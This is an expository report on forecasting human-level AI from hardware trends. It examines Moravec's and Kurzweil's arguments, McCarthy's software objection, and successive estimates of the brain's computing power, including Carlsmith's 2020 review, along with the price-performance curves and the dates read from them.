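# Predicting machine intelligence from hardware trends: Moravec, Kurzweil and the objection from software

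## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

One method of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the price of computing. The forecaster estimates how fast a computer must run to do the work of a human brain, then extends the historical fall in the cost of computing to find the year when a machine that fast becomes cheap. Hans Moravec developed the method from the 1970s on, and Ray Kurzweil popularized it around 2000. Both expected the software to be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Critics answered that fast computers are of little help if people don't know what programs to run on them.

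Forecasters still rely on computing trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists models based on processing power and hardware investment among the field's main methods, alongside expert surveys and prediction markets.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec is a roboticist who spent much of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. He came to the question as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time, so doing the work of a whole nervous system had to be still further out of reach.

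Moravec set out to predict the year in which a robot's "brain" would be affordable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected supercomputers to be powerful enough well before then, but thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to simulate one person when millions of real people were available for less. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once the computer inside them cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He also had in mind a machine with a body. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described robots loosely retracing the evolution of animals as their computers became more powerful, from the competence of simple invertebrates to that of reptiles and onward.

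Kurzweil, an inventor and author whose work included speech recognition, first became interested in trends for business reasons. He explains in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because the market is not ready, even when their inventions work, so he began to model how technologies develop over time. These models grew into the general thesis of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. His best-documented example is computing.

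From this he drew two separate predictions. The first is a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. He told O'Keefe in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) that he had "consistently said 2029" for a working artificial brain. The second is the "Singularity", a period of change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, which he put at about 2045. He got the later date by comparing the computing power the world produces each year with that of all human brains combined. The argument below concerns the earlier prediction, which compares a single machine with a single brain.

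### The premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning common to both men runs as follows.

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows at a steady exponential rate, and will go on doing so.
2. The human brain does a finite amount of computing, and people can estimate how fast a computer would have to run to match it.
3. Affordable computers will therefore reach that speed in a year that one can calculate.
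4. The software for human-level AI will follow soon after the hardware.
5. Human-level AI will therefore arrive near that year.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so the argument depends on steps 1, 2 and 4. If computing gets cheaper more slowly than expected, or the brain does more than expected, the predicted date moves by a calculable amount. If step 4 is wrong, human-level AI may come decades after the calculated year, or before it, and we can't find out which by correcting the graph.

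Step 4 is the most disputed. Critics object that building faster chips does not show us how intelligence works, and that nobody can write the software without understanding this. If they are right, the calculated year is only when a cheap machine could run such a program if one existed.

Moravec and Kurzweil both addressed software. Moravec based step 4 on the record of his own field, arguing that its programs had improved about as fast as researchers got access to faster machines. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected to get the rest by reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning it in fine detail and copying its design. The forecasting research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book and finds a gap at this point. Kurzweil claims that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially,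 but he never compares that growth, in years, with the growth of hardware. The gap is serious because a growth rate can't be used to predict when there will be enough of something unless one also knows how much is needed. Kurzweil had an estimate of the hardware needed to match the brain, but no such figure for understanding it.

In this report, "human-level AI" means a machine that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. Other definitions lead to different forecasts, which people in the field call *timelines*. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target also requires businesses to put the machines to work, but 69 years is a large gap for a difference in wording.

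### Speed, price and Moore's Law

Hardware is computing machinery. Writers on this subject sometimes call the brain "wetware" when they treat it as the same sort of machinery. Software is everything that determines what a computer does with its speed and memory, including programs that people write line by line and settings that a computer computes from data.

The usual measure of speed is operations per second. Moravec uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Kurzweil uses "calculations per second". Present-day writers mostly use FLOP/s, which counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. These units are not strictly interchangeable, but the differences are small compared with the factors of thousands and millions in the argument. A brain estimate in any of these units is the speed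 of a computer that could do the brain's job, not a count of events in the brain. This is one reason careful people arrive at very different figures (Kurzweil's is 200 times Moravec's).

A computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec found that the two had grown roughly in proportion throughout the history of computing, at about one megabyte for each MIPS, and he estimated that the brain has a similar ratio. He could therefore base his forecast on speed without forecasting memory separately.

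Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum, usually $1,000, buys. Moore's Law is different, although people often use its name for both. Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. His law does not measure speed or price. Kurzweil preferred speed per dollar because it also reflects improvements in design, such as having a processor work on several instructions at once, and because it applies to machines older than the chip. His graph begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census.

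The distinction affects what counts as evidence against step 1. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and some other technology, perhaps circuits built in three dimensions, to keep improving price-performance. A long stall in how much computing power $1,000 buys would therefore refute him, but proof that transistors have stopped shrinking would not.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

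A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty by about a million.

On an ordinary graph such a quantity seems to stay flat for years and then shoot upward, which makes the graph hard to read. Moravec and Kurzweil both used a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by a constant factor each year then rises by the same distance each year, and its graph is a straight line. If price-performance starts at P and doubles every D years, then after t years it is P × 2^(t/D). The logarithm of that is log P + (t/D) × log 2, the equation of a line with slope (log 2)/D. If a graph bends upward even on this scale, the doubling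 time is getting shorter, and both men reported such a bend in their data.

The crossing date is the year in which a given class of computer reaches the brain estimate. If B is the brain estimate, P is the computing power the money buys today, and D is the doubling time in years, the wait is D × log₂(B/P) years. A machine that falls short by a factor of a million needs about 20 doublings, which take about 20 years at one doubling a year and 40 years at one every two years.

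A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date when hardware matches the brain by about 3.3 years if computing power doubles every year, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two. Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that errors of orders of magnitude would shift his dates by a relatively small number of years. He was right if computing power doubles as rapidly as he assumed, but with a doubling time of three years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by about 30 years.

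### Training a neural network and running it

Much of the later dispute concerns a kind of software called a neural network. It consists of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights come from training, not from a programmer. During training, the computer runs the network on a great many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the network means passing new inputs through it.

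Training and running put different demands on hardware. Running requires a certain speed, measured in operations per second, and estimates of the brain's computing power use the same unit. Training requires a total number of operations, called the training compute, which may be enormous. For example, a computer that does 10^14 operations per second would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. A $1,000 machine might therefore be fast enough to run a mind but far too slow to train one.

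Both men saw that training, the expensive part, need happen only once. Moravec imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, doing the training and copying the results into every robot sold. Kurzweil described spending years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, after which any personal computer could load the trained patterns in seconds. This is a sound reason to base a forecast of widespread use on cheap machines, but it doesn't explain who pays for the first copy, and none of the five steps includes that cost.

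### McCarthy and the view that computers were already fast enough

The dispute over step 4 predates the graphs. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) sought funding for a workshop at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

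McCarthy kept to this view after moving to Stanford, where he became Moravec's advisor. Moravec remembers him joking that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins, which implies that the scarce ingredient was ideas. A version from 1978, in Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

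The two men set out their disagreement in writing in May 1976. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the laboratory's computers were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and he attributed the field's disappointing progress to this gap. He compared AI to early aviation, arguing that even a shingle will fly with a strong enough engine and that designers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He added that most AI problems already had known brute-force solutions, but existing machines were too slow to carry them out.

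McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, notes dated 29 May. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He called the remark about brute-force solutions "simply false" and proposed a test. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec could run the program on an existing machine and wait for the result. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 should be able to process one large picture fully in 160,000 seconds, and a newer model in 32,000, or about nine hours.

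It is a good reply to the claim that the solutions were already known, but a weaker one to the comparison with aviation, because a researcher who waits nine hours for each picture can try very few ideas in a year. McCarthy partly conceded this when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) repeated the sentence about brute force and accused the field of having swept the shortage of computing power "under the rug", partly for fear of losing its funding.

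McCarthy made two claims. The first is that important ideas were missing, so speed alone could not be counted on. The second, which is stronger and does not follow from the first, is that the computers of the time were already fast enough. He still held the second claim three decades later, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier would have been enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has written such a program. This does not refute him, since one may still exist, but it leaves the claim with very little support.

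The weaker claim is the one that threatens the forecasts. McCarthy (2004) argued in a set of lecture slides that if human-level AI depends on fundamental new ideas, nobody can say when it will come. He put the wait at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" and rejected the idea, which he attributed to Kurzweil, that AI has its own Moore's Law. He thought that neither another factor of 1,000 in speed nor bigger neural nets would be enough. The remark about neural nets looks weaker now, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, though their designers needed new ideas as well as size. McCarthy also conceded in the slides that a system that learned or evolved might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining the understanding he was after, and this concession matters more than his forecast.

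Moravec gave his considered answer in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*. He wrote that the belief that hardware was sufficient and only concepts were lacking could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, which alone would swamp any computer built by then. He conceded that some very abstract program with humanlike intelligence might run on existing computers, but thought that finding it might take geniuses lifetimes of work or be beyond human ability altogether. He expected growing computer power, with trial and error wherever insight failed, to produce humanlike intelligence before anyone found such a program.

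## How much computing the brain does

Moravec also used his work on vision to estimate how much computing the brain does. The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its job fairly well, and Moravec had spent years writing programs that did something similar for robots. He could work out how fast a computer must run to replace a retina, then scale that speed up to the size of the brain.

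### The retina calculation

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass their signals through several kinds of nerve cell, or neuron, to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. In his 1998 paper, Moravec took each fibre to report on one small patch of the image, signalling either an edge (a difference in brightness between neighbouring points) or motion (a difference from one moment to the next). The retina seemed to process about ten of these million-point images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

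1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's earlier figures were lower. He later recalled that his first attempt, in the early 1970s, compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and came to about 10^12. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he did the retina calculation and scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. For the 1998 book *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. He used 10^9 for the retina both times, so the tenfold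 increase came entirely from the change in scaling method.

Neither ratio is precise. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the brain estimate 10^12 rather than 10^13. Getting the higher figure requires leaving the light-sensitive cells out of the count. The retina's volume is also uncertain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a figure of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large and cuts the estimate to 4 × 10^12. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), Moravec himself called this step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until somebody found a better one.

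### The Deep Blue check

Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate. In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its special-purpose chips processed moves at a rate that would have taken a general-purpose computer 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue applied about the same computing power to the game, and their roughly equal play supports the estimate.

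Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 is Deep Blue's speed divided by the brain estimate that Moravec wanted to check. His 1988 estimate would have given about 1/3, and an estimate of 10^16 would have given about 1/3,300. Any of these could seem plausible. Moravec thought that people were far less efficient than this at some tasks, since he rated human ability at general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of his figure for the whole brain. People are presumably less efficient at chess than at seeing and more efficient at it than at long division, but 1/30 is a guess within that range. The comparison also assumes that Deep Blue and Kasparov got equal value from each operation, although they chose their moves in very different ways. At most, the match is evidence against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov could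 not have used more computing power than his whole brain has.

Moravec also supported his estimate of the brain's speed by noting that the brain seems to have one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. He estimated its memory at about one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). But computers usually have that ratio because it suits their buyers, and Moravec listed machines with higher and lower ratios. The number of synapses is therefore little evidence of the brain's speed.

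### Sandberg's objections

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) collects comments on the paper and Moravec's replies, published in the same journal. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, made the most detailed criticism of the brain estimate. He doubted that the retina could stand in for the rest of the brain, because the retina is highly optimised for one job, has a very regular structure and must be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might do much more computing in the same space.

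Sandberg also thought that Moravec should have scaled by neuron count, because tissues with different structures can't be compared by volume. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as a retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But those ratios give 10^12 to 10^13 operations per second, which would make Moravec's figure one or two orders of magnitude too large.

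His other estimate is higher and does not use the retina. He assumed that the cortex has 30 billion neurons in columns of about 100, which makes roughly 10^8 columns, and that each column acts as a single unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between them. If each link carries about 100 spikes (brief electrical pulses from a neuron) a second, the total is 10^16 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, a computer would need 10^16 instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's estimate.

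This result depends heavily on the size of a column, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Neuroscientists disagree about what a column is, and Carlsmith cites a source that puts 1,000 to 10,000 cells in each. With 1,000 cells per column and everything else unchanged, Sandberg's steps give 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure.

Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing computer equivalent. He defended scaling by volume because two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one twice as large, so he expected natural selection to favour brains that got the most computing out of each cubic centimetre, however many neurons that took. His estimate might still be too high, because the importance of vision and the need for a thin retina could have made it denser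 in computation than average neural tissue, or too low, because the need to be transparent could have limited its computing.

This is a fair argument for preferring volume to neuron count, but it doesn't make the estimate much more reliable, since Moravec could not say whether it was too high or too low, or by how much. He was more certain that Sandberg's count of spikes was a poor measure of computing: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". His own estimate from the early 1970s had used the same kind of count.

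### Imitating a function and simulating its parts

Moravec gave a similar answer to another commentator, Paul Hughes, who thought that microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton, might process information inside every neuron. If they did, Hughes argued, Moravec was wrong to treat neurons as simple switches and would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold.

Moravec replied that he had started from what a whole piece of tissue does, rather than from its neurons, and asked what a computer would need to do the same. If microtubules help the retina find edges, his estimate already includes their contribution. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, saw no evidence that microtubules had anything to do with computation in the brain, and noted that animals and plants have them in all their cells.

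The reply works for the retina if Moravec had a full account of what the retina does. He acknowledged that his account might be incomplete, adding the qualification "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Carlsmith lists several functions that Moravec did not count, including anticipating the path of a moving object, signalling that an expected flash did not appear, and adapting to changes in light level. The calculation would also miss any mechanism that matters in the cortex but not in the retina.

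Even so, Moravec was right that imitating a function usually takes less computing than simulating the parts that perform it. His estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that would each reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, using a million instructions per second.

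Carlsmith illustrates the difference with computers. The V100, an Nvidia processor, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that a machine would need 2 × 10^19 operations per second to match it. The V100 actually performs about 10^14, 200,000 times fewer. Programmers have also simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. Although their computer's clock was a thousand times faster than the original chip's, the simulated chip ran at a thousandth of the original's speed.

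A computer may also be able to do the brain's work with less computation than simulating every neuron would take. Neurons are slow and unreliable, so large groups may carry the same information to guard against error, which a digital computer doesn't need to do. Carlsmith cites evidence that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. But a programmer can use this only by knowing what function the neurons perform, and researchers know much less about that for most of the cortex than the good deal they knew for the retina.

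### Kurzweil's figures

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and an assumed 200 calculations a second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which he described as conservatively high.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives separate figures for imitating the brain and simulating it. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10^16 calculations per second. For a simulation that also captures the complex behaviour of each neuron and connection, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 signals per second and 10^3 calculations per signal to get 10^19. He thought the lower figure would be enough for a machine with human abilities, and that only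 copying a particular person's mind might need the higher one.

Kurzweil reached the lower figure by extending Moravec's method to other parts of the brain. Besides the retina estimate, he used one based on a program that locates sounds about as well as people do. The program needed 10^11 calculations per second to do the work of at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which implies about 10^14 for the whole brain. Another estimate came from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second, which implies about 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil argued that the similarity of the results supported the method, and he rounded up to 10^16 to be safe.

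The estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Kurzweil scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons. Scaling the retina by neurons too would give 10^12 or 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. The computing per neuron also differs, from about 10 operations per second in Moravec's retina estimate to 10,000 in the cerebellum simulation. Either the two regions really differ a thousandfold, and neither is a reliable guide to the rest of the brain, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

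### Carlsmith's study

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 review, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He set out to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can perform, given the right software, but not the smallest such number. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but would not learn whether a better design could use far fewer.

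Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought the average neuron most plausibly fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes therefore arrive at synapses each second. A simple model needs about one operation to calculate the effect of each arrival, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to cover complications and learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Most of the difference from Kurzweil's 2001 figure comes from the firing rate, since Kurzweil assumed that every connection does 200 calculations a second.

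A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. With the very simple units used in artificial neural networks, this takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, it takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thought this was more detail than necessary. Brain cells also affect one another in other ways, including through chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and signals from cells that are not neurons. Many of these are slow or imprecise, and Carlsmith guessed they would add little to the total.

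These choices could be badly wrong. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, the starting point would be 10^17 to 10^18. One research group trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21. Carlsmith still found the reasons to expect a lower number, such as redundancy among neurons, more persuasive than those for a higher one. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

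Carlsmith also revisited Moravec's method. Starting from the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina, he scaled up by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got estimates for the brain from 10^12 to 10^15. More recently, two groups had trained neural networks to predict the firing of individual ganglion cells. Carlsmith estimated that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. That implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

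Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence. He was unsure how much more computing the networks would need when extended to a million cells, and nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. There is good reason to suspect that they didn't, because a network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories can handle ten pictures a second on about 10^10 FLOP/s. It would be odd if the retina, which only prepares the image for the rest of the brain, needed a thousand times as much. Carlsmith made a separate estimate by comparing image-sorting networks with the visual cortex, the region that analyses what the eyes see. It came to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he had to guess what share of the region's work the networks reproduce, and he called his inputs "very made-up".

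Two further methods don't depend on knowing what any region does. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work by operations of that kind, so this isn't a strict ceiling on what a computer might need to match it, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement was far lower. For the other method, AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second and multiplied that by the ratio of calculation to communication in eight leading supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this result without checking it.

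Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His central figure is ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, so a much more thorough investigation produced a similar estimate. That is mildly reassuring, but the estimates share many inputs, such as the number of neurons, and nobody has tested any of them by building a machine that does everything a brain does. Carlsmith's preferred range of 10^13 to 10^17 still spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings of computing power.

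| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Spikes between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
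| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of brain regions | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed simulation of neurons and connections | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Moravec's retina figure, scaled in five ways | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
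| AI Impacts, reported by Carlsmith | Communication between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Energy limit for an ideal 20-watt computer | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Overall judgement | 10^15 probably enough |

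## The hardware trend and the dates read from it

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster needs a price trend. Moravec charted how many MIPS $1,000 bought in each year from 1900 on, and Kurzweil drew a similar chart in calculations per second. Both charts bend upward even on a logarithmic scale.

### Moravec's chart

Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. The gain between 1940 and 1980 was a millionfold, or one doubling every two years, as engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then with integrated circuits. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He posted the prices and speeds behind the chart online, in *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*.

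He thought the pace had quickened because the industry had grown larger and more competitive, and because engineers now used computers to design computers. A new generation took two years to bring out in the early 1980s and less than nine months by the late 1990s.

Many people in the chip industry expected the growth to end soon, but Moravec replied that they had said so before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers warned that the parts were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to print them, and that chips would soon overheat. The industry then solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he wrote. He expected existing methods to last another decade. After that he looked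 to components that exploit quantum effects and work better as they shrink. Switches made of single molecules were a more distant possibility.

He was right that the warnings of the 1990s were premature. But the quantum components he was counting on never replaced conventional transistors, which chip makers are still shrinking. He extrapolated from one industry's success over a few decades, and that could not show how fast the next improvements would come.

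### Moravec's successive forecasts

Moravec's predicted dates shifted a good deal over 25 years, mainly because he kept changing his mind about who would pay for the machine. By his own account, he first wrote the argument up in 1974, with a chart showing the price of a transistor falling a hundredfold per decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. At that rate a millionfold shortfall would take 30 years to close. He thought a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could close it in about ten on the same price trend, by spending a few billion dollars to wire together a million of the new one-chip computers. He made the same ten-year forecast in his 1978 article.

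No such programme appeared. By the end of the 1970s he was predicting a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even that much effort seemed unlikely, and he based his predictions instead on machines that people would buy anyway.

*Mind Children* (1988) put the requirement at 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The second machine is 10,000 times cheaper, so the two dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. In the preface to his next book, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled the personal computer's price in the 1988 forecast as $10,000 instead of $1,000, and he repeated the higher figure in 2004.

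By 1998 Moravec had raised the requirement to 10^14 instructions per second, and his paper predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. The prediction did not depend on the very fast growth of the late 1990s. The paper gives 500 MIPS as the power available to an individual AI program in 1998, which is 17.6 doublings short of 10^14. Doubling every year would close the gap by about 2016, and doubling every 18 months would close it by about 2024. Researchers' machines may have cost more than $1,000, which would add a year or two. The preface, written the same year, allowed 40 years for "humanlike competence" in a $1,000 computer, so he may have been leaving some time to write the programs.

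### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had a more general reason to expect the trend to continue. He argued that any one technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, and then levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. As it nears its limits, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and the replacement begins its own S-curve. The overall trend can therefore stay exponential although no single technology does. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published by Edge, Kurzweil counted five technologies in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

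Five technologies give only four handovers. These are reasonable evidence that industry looks hard for a successor when an old method runs out, but they don't guarantee that a successor exists or will be ready in time to prevent a slowdown. Kurzweil also applied the law to technology in general. In *The Singularity*, also published by Edge, he claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. That claim can't be tested like one about the price of computing, because progress in general has no agreed unit.

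The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* turns the law into equations. Let V be the speed of computing that a unit of money buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and t time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts from two assumptions. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, since faster computers help people learn how to build better ones:

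V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and therefore W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. To get a doubling time that shrinks, Kurzweil added a third assumption, that the resources N devoted to computing also grow exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources multiplied by speed:

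dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

ln W = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t) + a constant.

Here the logarithm of W grows exponentially, so W grows as a double exponential and its graph bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. The feedback between computers and knowledge produces the first exponential, and the growing budget alone produces the second.

Kurzweil called the assumption V = c₁W conservative, because separate inventions tend to multiply one another's benefits. The other assumption is more doubtful, because it implies that a given amount of computing and money always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Suppose instead that the yield depends on V^a, where a is below 1 because the easy discoveries come first. With a fixed budget, W then grows only as a power of t, which is slower than any exponential. With an exponentially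 growing budget, W settles into ordinary rather than double exponential growth. If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considered this case and rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found the same sensitivity in other growth models, where even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Kurzweil's results therefore depend on exact proportionality, so the proportionality needs to be checked against data.

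### Kurzweil's dates

For his dates Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the fitted curve is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, around 2023. He expects one cent to buy the same amount around 2037, and $1,000 to buy 10^26, his figure for ten billion brains, around 2049.

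The doubling time implied by this curve is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and eight months in 2049. The later dates depend heavily on the doubling time continuing to shrink. If it had stayed at its 2000 value, the machine that matches one human brain would arrive in about 2026 instead of 2023, and the machine that matches all human brains would arrive in about 2066 instead of 2049.

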